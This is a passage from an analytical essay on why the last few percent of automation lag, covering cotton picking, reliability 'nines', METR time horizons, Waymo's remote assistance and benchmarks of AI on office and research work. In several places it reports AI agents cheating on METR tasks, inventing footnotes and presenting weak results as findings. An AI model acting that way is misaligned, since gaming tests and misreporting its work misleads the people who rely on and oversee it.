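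The long delay in automating cotton picking came at the beginning. Inventors patented picking machines from 1850, but for about ninety years none worked well enough to sell widely, and large-scale production began only in the late 1940s. Machines harvested about 8% of the American crop in 1950, about half in 1960 and about 96% in 1968. The share picked by hand halved every eleven years at the 1950s rate and every little more than two years at the 1960s rate.

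Farmers changed the cotton crop to suit the picking machine. They planted varieties whose bolls opened at about the same time and sprayed the fields to remove the leaves before harvest. Cotton gins added equipment to clean the dirtier cotton that machines brought in. Many small farms gave up cotton altogether because a picking machine was too expensive. If they had kept growing it, they might have been slow to automate, as the small telephone exchanges were. AT&T could not stop serving small towns because it had committed itself to universal service.

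People still pick nearly all fresh strawberries. Ripe and unripe fruit grow on the same plant for months, so pickers have to come back every few days. Each time, they have to find the ripe berries under the leaves and pick them without bruising the fruit or harming the plant. A cotton harvester can clear a field in one or two passes, and lint doesn't bruise. In the 1960s, California growers went from harvesting almost none of their canning tomatoes by machine to harvesting nearly all of them that way in well under ten years, helped by a tougher variety that ripened all at once. Crews kept picking tomatoes for fresh sale by hand.

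If "harvesting crops" is a single task, machines do most of it, but progress has stalled on delicate fruit. If each crop is a separate task, cotton harvesting is fully automated, while automation of strawberry harvesting has hardly begun.

### The last tenth compared

The table below compares the last 10 percentage points of each automation with the 80 before them. The Bell dates are estimates. If dial's share rose in a straight line from 1919 to 1930, it passed 10% in about 1923. If it then kept rising at its 1930s pace, except for about four years of wartime interruption, it passed 90% in about 1955. The shares also measure different things: telephones, letters, new elevators and harvested crops.

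Completed automations are a biased sample because they leave out tasks on which machines stopped at 95%. Address reading is included here only because USPS happened to keep the remaining work in one building. Any automation with a known end date must also have finished faster than a constant halving rate would allow, since repeatedly halving the share of work left to humans never brings it to zero.

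| Task | Years from 10% to 90% | Years from 90% to the end | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local switching, Bell System | About 30 | 20 to 25 | Start: a business built around operators. End: small savings in small markets |
| Reading addresses on letters, USPS | Unknown; from under 50% to 99% in about 20 | Unfinished; about 99% since 2015 | Illegible or incomplete addresses, and little money to save |
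| Running elevators (new installations) | About 10 | Decades in older buildings | Start: distrust and inadequate controls. End: old equipment |
| Picking cotton, United States | About 15 | About 5 | Start: ninety years without a good machine |
| Picking fresh strawberries | Not begun | Not begun | Delicate fruit that ripens unevenly |

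## Why each further gain in reliability is costly

The Postal Service's keyers see only the mail that its machines can't read. Many machines can't flag the cases they fail on. Suppose a program drafts 100 contracts and makes a serious mistake in five, but nothing marks which five. Someone then has to read all 100, even though the program drafted 95 of them correctly.

### Checking the work or doing it by hand

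Suppose a report takes a person 60 minutes to write and 15 minutes to check. A machine's draft costs almost nothing, and the person rewrites any draft that turns out to be wrong. If the machine gets a fraction *p* of the reports right, the average report takes

15 + 60 × (1 − *p*)

minutes of human time. The machine saves time if this is less than 60, which means if *p* is above 25%. In general, the break-even success rate is the time it takes to check the work divided by the time it takes to do it. If checking took 50 minutes, the machine would have to be right 83% of the time.

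An unreliable machine can therefore be worth using if its work is easy to check, but later improvements save little time. Human time per report falls from 45 minutes at 50% success to 21 minutes at 90%, 15.6 at 99% and 15.1 at 99.9%. Engineers call each tenfold cut in the failure rate a "nine" of reliability, after the nines in these percentages. Here the second nine saves more than five minutes and the third about half a minute.

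The last 15 minutes disappear only when the firm stops checking. That pays if

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*,

where *c* is the cost of a check and *L* is the loss from a mistake that slips through, including any legal liability. At $60 an hour, a check costs $15. If a mistake costs $1,000, the firm can stop checking at about 98.5% success. If a mistake costs $100,000, the machine has to reach 99.985%. (This assumes that the check catches every mistake. A worse check is worth less, so the firm could drop it sooner.) Between 99% and 99.985%, the failure rate falls by a factor of 67 while human time per report hardly changes. Measured by hours, automation would stall at about 75% and then jump to 100%.

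The firm also has to know the failure rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 1.5%, the firm needs about 200 reports in a row without a mistake. For 0.015%, it needs about 20,000. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many trials to verify, however hard the reduction was to achieve.

### Long chains of steps

A task with many steps can fail often even when each step is reliable. If a task has *n* steps, each succeeds independently with probability *q*, and one failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability *q* to the power *n*. With 99% success per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs 99.99% success per step, or one failure in 10,000 steps.

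This calculation assumes that failures are independent and cannot be corrected. If a machine detects and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its reliability at each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its success rate on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Learning to correct mistakes may be easier than learning to avoid them.

AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, roughly follow the formula in controlled tests. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) recorded 10,664 attempts at tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric decline fit the results best, meaning that each extra step removed the same fraction of the remaining successes. In the others, strong models stayed close to perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly.

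The formula may overestimate success on long tasks, because each step can become less reliable as the task gets longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes four experiments with two AI models that compared a short version of a task with one that had twice as many steps. Zhao scored only the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Average accuracy on those steps was lower in the long version in all four experiments. Longer lists in the instructions seemed to account for much of the drop.

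### How much work a nine takes

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving for five years. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a podcast interview from October 2025, he said of reliability that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. Karpathy guessed that Tesla had gone through two or three nines in those five years.

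In *The March of Nines*, published in The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly attributes the equal-work rule to "workplace folklore" and adds that some technologists put the cost of each nine at ten times that of the last. Kelly argues that the cost rises because more of the same effort won't produce the next nine, so engineers have to invent or reorganise something. Kelly estimates that full autonomy for self-driving cars may take as much effort again as has been spent so far.

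These rules sound alike but imply very different timelines. Suppose a team working at a constant pace has taken five years to reach 99% reliability. The table shows how many years in total it would need to reach higher levels.

| Work needed for each nine | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last nine | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| As much as all earlier nines together | 10 | 20 | 40 |
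| Ten times the last nine | 50 | 505 | 5,050 |

Even under Karpathy's rule, the work needed for each percentage point rises steeply. The second nine removes nine points of failure, and the third removes nine-tenths of a point for the same work. But the failure rate halves at a constant pace, so measured in halvings, the last few percent are no harder than the rest. The team never reaches zero failures, but it only has to reach the point where checking is no longer worthwhile. Under the other two rules, each halving takes longer than the one before, and a task that needs one or two more nines than expected can be automated decades late.

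Neither Karpathy nor Kelly offers measurements. Karpathy's count of Tesla's nines was a recollection, and an uncertain one.

### From a 50% time horizon to a 99% one

The best measurements of AI reliability on longer work come from METR, a research nonprofit that times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts its success rate from how long a task takes people. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that rate is 80%.

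Philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to extend these figures to higher success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

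*S*(*t*) = 0.5 ^ (*t* / *T*₅₀).

Setting *S* to *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5.

At 80% reliability, the ratio of logarithms is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. At 99%, the ratio is 0.0145, so the horizon is about one sixty-ninth as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, as in 99.9% and 99.99%, divides the horizon by ten again.

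METR's more recent results don't fit a constant failure rate well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, and the last column is calculated from those values.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
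| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

A constant failure rate implies a ratio of 3.1 between the 50% and 80% horizons, and every model in the table exceeds it. Ord dropped this assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which replaces *t* / *T*₅₀ in the formula with (*t* / *T*₅₀)^*k*. A value of *k* below 1 means the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and AI agents cluster around 0.6. That value implies a ratio of 6.6, close to the ratios for most models in the table. It also makes the 99% horizon about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, or 37 seconds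 for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

Nobody knows whether ten minutes or 37 seconds is closer to the truth. METR uses a third curve, which fits slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, predicts a 99% horizon twenty times as long. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take many more tasks, all very short.

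The horizons at both success rates are growing at about the same speed. In METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. METR now estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, and still describes the two trends as very similar. The 80% horizon therefore trails the 50% horizon by a fairly constant length of time. If the 80% horizon is a sixth of the 50% one, it will reach today's 50% horizon after 2.6 doublings, which would take about eleven months at that rate.

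A similar calculation gives the time needed to add a nine on a task of fixed length. With *k* at 0.6, cutting the failure rate tenfold requires a horizon 46 times as long, which takes 5.5 doublings, or about two years at the recent pace. On this evidence, each nine takes the same time, as it would under Karpathy's rule if effort were constant. But effort has grown. If the computation behind leading systems keeps doubling every six months, as it did in the decade before Korinek and Suh wrote, it will grow about fifteenfold in those two years. That increase is closer to the harshest rule in the table of nines, although one large training run improves reliability on thousands of tasks at once, while Tesla's engineers were working on only one.

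Horizons also don't show how failures are distributed across tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao proves that differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the apparent decline in failure rates even if the rate within each task were constant or rising. A firm that can tell these groups of tasks apart can automate some completely and leave others to people, whereas it would have to check everything if failures were random.

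These measurements are becoming less useful at the top of the range. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and METR (2026) could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because its estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Cheating also makes results harder to check, since a reviewer has to establish that the agent did the work and didn't merely pass the test. Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

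### Robotaxis and the people behind them

Driving is the best-documented case of a task that machines could mostly do early on but that then needed years of further work. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

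When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it still asks a remote assistance agent, whose advice it can accept or reject. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, so Kelly's claim that Waymo still needs one remote person per car is far too high. Karpathy's milder claim that companies have moved the person out of sight instead of removing them is partly right.

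Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, including time spent waiting for the next question. The cars drive 200,000 hours a week, assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour. Remote assistance therefore takes about 6% as many hours as human drivers would have spent, or less than two minutes per ride, which means Waymo had automated about 94% of driving as measured in hours.

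That figure leaves out a lot of human work. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40-hour weeks. Other people clean, charge and repair the cars, which many taxi drivers do or arrange themselves. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) also mentions a rider support team, incident managers on duty day and night, more than 100 specialists on call, and the manual retrieval of cars that cannot continue.

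Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Seven companies, including Waymo, refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars need help, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. California's regulator publishes a partial count. In that count, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter, or about four for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 per thousand miles, the same as in the second quarter.

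The lack of improvement might mean Waymo's progress has stalled, but two quarters is a short period, and the driving was getting harder. The cars began returning to freeways in late July, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes them meeting new situations as the service spreads to more cities. The rate would probably have fallen on easier miles.

If each vehicle keeps needing help at the same rate, the human work grows with the fleet. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). At February's ratio, it would need about 470 agents on duty. To manage with 70, it would have to cut the need for help per vehicle by 85%, close to the 90% cut that adds one nine of reliability.

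A car that stops for help every 200 miles can still be very safe, because stopping turns a possible accident into a delay. Sataua reports that, according to Waymo, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Stopping for help depends on the car recognising that it is in trouble. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. Six days later, citing this and an incident involving Highway Patrol cars, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused its freeway rides everywhere. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Each order of magnitude in safety adds another nine to the reliability required, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

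Many failures can also happen at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and by about 5 p.m. requests were coming in faster than agents could answer them. Cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended service an hour later. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area that day, though not all of them were because of the lights. A company that relies on people to handle rare failures has to employ enough of them for the largest surge in requests or accept that the service will sometimes stop.

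### Too little practice

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies. But an operator who seldom controls the process by hand becomes slower and clumsier at it, and knows less about its current state when something goes wrong. The first operators of an automated plant may cope because they once ran it manually, but their successors lack that experience.

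In 2009, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

Bainbridge also pointed out that people watching a display on which almost nothing happens lose attention within about half an hour. Waymo's agents avoid this by answering questions instead of monitoring cars. So do the remote staff of the driverless-truck company Aurora, who work 12-hour shifts, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). As a result, nobody may be watching when a vehicle fails to detect its own mistake.

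Pooling rare failures in one place helps people stay skilled at handling them. A pilot may go a whole career without a serious failure. But if cars' failure rate falls tenfold and a remote centre covers ten times as many of them, its agents get as much practice as before. Pooling also lets the Postal Service's keyers read difficult addresses all day. It works less well for the rarest problems, such as a citywide blackout, and for work that needs someone on the spot. Remote agents also make mistakes. According to Senator Markey's office, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information.

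Training can replace some of the missing practice, but it has to cover situations that trainees may never meet, and it doesn't get cheaper as failures become rarer. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

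## Desk work: what AI systems still fail at

An AI system can get a date wrong in a letter, or write a flawless letter to a customer who should have had a phone call instead. Better reliability prevents the wrong dates, but knowing when to phone may depend on something that everyone in the office knows and nobody has written down. If the last few percent of desk work are unusually hard to automate, the need for this kind of knowledge is a likely cause.

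### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to recognise a face or sense that a negotiation is about to fail. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell." For decades this limited automation, because programmers had to write down every rule a computer followed. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used this idea to sort work into tasks that follow explicit rules, such as record-keeping and calculation, and tasks that don't, such as legal writing, medical diagnosis and truck driving. Autor later named this obstacle to automation Polanyi's paradox.

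Machine learning weakened the paradox by replacing rules with examples. Nobody can list everything that separates a handwritten N from an R, but a program can learn the difference from many labelled letters. Language models learn in a similar way from text, and then from people's ratings or automatic checks of their answers. A model can learn a skill that nobody has described if the examples contain evidence of it.

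AI systems still fail at desk work when they have no examples to learn from and no score to practise against. Local context often goes unrecorded. A manager may know that one supplier always invoices late and that the finance director hates surprises. Anyone in the office could say so, so this isn't tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, but a model can't learn it if nobody has written it down. Taste is closer to what Polanyi meant. An editor can prefer one draft to another without being able to explain why, and an equally experienced colleague may prefer the other, so the examples can contradict each other. Some goals don't exist until the work is under way. A client who asks for a website that "feels more modern" may need to see and reject three versions before knowing what that means.

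Some of these obstacles will probably last longer than others. A company can pay to record its local context, and models can learn tastes that many people share from enough ratings. But when a client has not yet formed a goal, someone still has to decide what the client wants.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes what went wrong when a staff writer at the research group gave AI agents three real tasks early in 2026. The first was to rebuild the web page where visitors can run *GATE*, the group's model of AI and growth. The agent had the paper, the original page and its documentation. It produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's. The second task was to write an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors and stiff passages that the writer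 preferred to start again. The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Substack. The agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

The article was the only task that agents failed partly for lack of taste. The wrong predictions and invented footnotes were ordinary errors that a careful check would catch, so a lack of tacit knowledge explains only some of the agents' failures that winter. The writer gave even odds that AI would manage the web page by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by about the end of 2028.

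### Six thousand office tasks

The broadest test of AI on ordinary desk work is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech research group. The researchers selected the O\*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. For 6,648 of these tasks, they collected 12,078 specific assignments and gave each one to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the job then rated more than 60,000 answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than an average worker's.

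Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' rate of acceptable answers rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Task length had little effect on success. A task ten times as long lowered the success rate from 60% to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, the slope was four times as steep, and the same increase in length lowered the success rate from 60% to 34%. Even the best models reached a predicted 80% success rate only on office tasks of about five minutes or less. Long chains of steps therefore explain much less of the failure in office writing than in software. The kind of work made a larger difference. Models succeeded on 50%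 of legal tasks and 69% of the text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair.

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for better work. They consider this a fast scenario because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may slow.

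The projection stops short of 100% because of the curve they chose. Their formula is

log (*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + δ*R* + β log₁₀ *T*,

where *p* is the chance that a rater finds the answer acceptable, *R* is the model's release date and *T* is the time the task takes a person. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each year of progress multiplies the odds by the same factor, and however large the odds become, *p* never reaches 1.

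A rise from 60% to 70% in fifteen months takes the odds of success from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of 1.42 a year. At that pace, the success rate on tasks of an hour and a half would reach 90% in mid-2029, 95% in mid-2031, 99% in 2036 and 99.9% in 2042. Gains in percentage points would slow sharply, but each halving of the failure rate would take slightly less time than the one before. Going from 40% failure to 20% would take 2.8 years, and going from 10% to 5% would take 2.1.

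The projection therefore can't support or refute the idea that the last few percent are disproportionately hard. Most of the data lies at success rates between 44% and 67%, so there is almost no evidence about what happens above 90%. Mertens and colleagues tried one alternative curve and got similar results, but they warn that other curves could give quite different dates for the highest success rates.

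Like METR's time horizons, these success rates don't show whether failures are spread over all tasks or concentrated in a few. There is a definite list of tasks left for people only if the failures are concentrated. In an interview with Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens says that a success rate doesn't mean firms can or should automate the same share of tasks today. People wouldn't score 100% either, since an experienced worker would presumably send back some colleagues' drafts.

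The study covers 6,648 of the 18,796 tasks in O\*NET, about 35%, and leaves out all purely physical work. The tasks it does cover are easier than they would be in an office, because each prompt had to contain all the relevant information. The models didn't have to find a file, use a company's software or ask a colleague a question, and the instructions limited their answers to 700 words. Somebody had already worked out which facts mattered, which is much of what workers use local context for. Even a 97% success rate in 2030 would therefore apply to tasks in which a person had already done one of the harder parts.

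### Following a benchmark to its end

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so it can show what happens when almost all of them are solved. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, has nearly reached that point. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier AI, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

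The failure rate fell from 95% to 2.4% in fourteen months, halving in under three months on average. If a few problems had been far harder than the rest, they should have stayed unsolved long after the others, but none did for much more than a year. GPT-6 Astra still missed about one problem in forty, but by then each problem had been solved by at least one AI, so its misses were failures of reliability.

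*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to ordinary work. It gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often evaluators found the result at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had been among the best models shortly before, scored about 21%.

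This is rapid progress on work that has no single correct answer, although the client's brief settles much of what the freelancer has to do. It isn't evidence about the last few percent, because the failure rate has not yet halved, falling from 97.5% to 58.7%, and the remaining projects could be slightly or far harder than the solved ones.

The last few points before a perfect benchmark score can be misleading because some of the test problems may be faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real problems in open-source software, and automatic tests check their fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

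Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's problems have tests that reject every correct answer. A perfect model would then score 95%. If a model's true failure rate halves three times, from 10% to 1.25%, its measured failure rate falls only from 14.5% to 6.2%. Someone who looked only at the scores would see them level off near 95% and might conclude that the remaining problems were extremely hard.

Scores can also be too high because models have seen some of the problems in training. A model that has seen the original repair may reproduce an arbitrary detail that a faulty test requires, and so pass where a correct but different solution would fail. A model that scores 98% on such a benchmark could therefore be less capable than one that scores 94%. Someone has to read the failed problems one by one before concluding that they are hard.

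### Work without an answer key

A computer can check the answers to FrontierMath's problems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be checked this way and on open-ended work. One plausible reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This method has driven the gains in mathematics and coding, but it is harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

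AI research contains both kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's coding agents, working without human help, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

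The gap between 79% and 25% doesn't fit the distinction between checkable and open-ended work, because the more checkable task has the lower score. Code that runs a model is fairly easy to check, since an engineer can test whether it works, whether it gives the right output and how fast it is. Deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy takes more judgement. The monitoring figure may overstate the agents' ability, though, because on many runs nothing goes wrong and the agent only has to leave them alone. Complicated engineering can evidently be hard for agents even when there is a test for success.

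These in-house results are much lower than benchmark scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmarks for September 2026, with an estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's own work, a 133-fold difference. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a machine can mark. But OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and they may hand over harder tasks as agents improve. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI cautions, for the same reason, that the rise since March doesn't measure changes in the agents' ability alone.

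In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended research more directly. They asked an agent to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers, and for each question gave it six days, $3,000 to run its AI model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6.

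The agents had proposed directions much like those of the human researchers. They then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed their approach. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

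Some of these failures are failures of taste, such as misjudging what makes a paper worth publishing, but the agents also broke strict length limits, which a simple program can check. The evidence is thin because the graders assessed only two papers and knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results, but developers have since released stronger models. Kapoor and Narayanan also co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent support for their claim about a chasm.

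METR provides some independent support. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

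TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests research judgement in isolation by having models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November 2026, Sarah Wang tested three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and one scored below 50%.

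With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. The results show that models are worse than people at this task, but they can't show whether newer models have become worse or just failed to improve. If people agree with the labels only 77% of the time, a model that scored 80% would already be better than they are, and the remaining 20 points would measure disagreement among experts, not work left to automate.

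### Is the gap growing?

The last column of the table shows the factor by which the odds of success grew per year, because this measure lets us compare results at both low and high success rates. For example, a rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 90% to 95% both roughly double the odds.

| Test | How success is decided | Earlier result | Later result | Growth in odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
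| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Fixed answers | 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | × 300 |
| Remote Labor Index | Comparison with a professional's work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | × 21 |
| OpenAI research tasks, 4–8 hours | OpenAI's estimate | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | × 9 |
| OpenAI research tasks, 2–4 hours | OpenAI's estimate | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | × 6 |
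| MIT office tasks, 1.5 hours | Ratings by experienced workers | 60% (mid-2024) | 70% (late 2025) | × 1.4 |

The order fits the claim by Kapoor and colleagues. The one test with fixed answers improved by far the fastest, and the gap between it and the Remote Labor Index grew from about 3 percentage points to 56. TASTE also fits, though it isn't in the table because it shows no clear trend.

This comparison is rough because the MIT figures stop in 2025, before most of the others begin, and cover a much wider range of work. The average success rate across varied tasks rises slowly even if AI systems go quickly from failure to success on each one, because they succeed at different tasks at different times. Developers also put more effort into mathematics and coding than into most office work, so some of the difference may reflect their priorities, which can change.

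A growing gap may also be temporary. If open-ended work follows the same path as mathematics a year or two later, the gap will widen at first, then close once mathematics scores have no room left to rise. The score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is already 97.6%, so its lead over the Remote Labor Index can hardly grow. If the odds of success on the Index kept multiplying by 21 a year, the Index would reach 97.6% in early 2028. If the odds only tripled each year, it would get there in mid-2030, and at the pace of the MIT tasks, in 2038. Two measurements a year apart aren't enough to tell which of these projections is closest to the truth.

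On FrontierMath, then, progress on the remaining problems came at least as easily as progress on the earlier ones. On tests whose answers are harder to check, no model has scored high enough to show whether the last tasks are disproportionately hard. The OpenAI figures are weak evidence that they aren't, since the odds of success rose faster on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects the last human work to lie outside lists of tasks. In his view, people can give an AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, but they keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He cites software as a precedent. A year before he wrote, many people expected software engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since more or less reached that point, he writes,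 and they ship software moderately faster but still need engineers.

The writer at Epoch AI describes how this might also happen with podcast interviews, which staff prepare for by drafting questions. If AI learns to write better questions, the human work shifts to understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups during the recording. Forecasts of when AI can do a job will tend to be too early if they define the job as a few tasks, because people don't notice the other tasks until AI has taken over the obvious ones.

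This prediction is hard to test with a benchmark because once an AI system can do a piece of interstitial work, anyone can say the work must have been specifiable after all. Counting how often people have to step in would be a fairer test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents at OpenAI completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention. If the time people spend on these interventions falls as steadily as failure rates, interstitial work is being automated too. If it levels off while success rates keep rising, Narayanan is right about where the last few percent are.

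## Physical work

Tests of desk work leave out jobs that involve handling objects or people, such as plumbing, cleaning and nursing. Many people expect machines to take over this work last, usually citing an observation from the 1980s.

### Moravec's paradox

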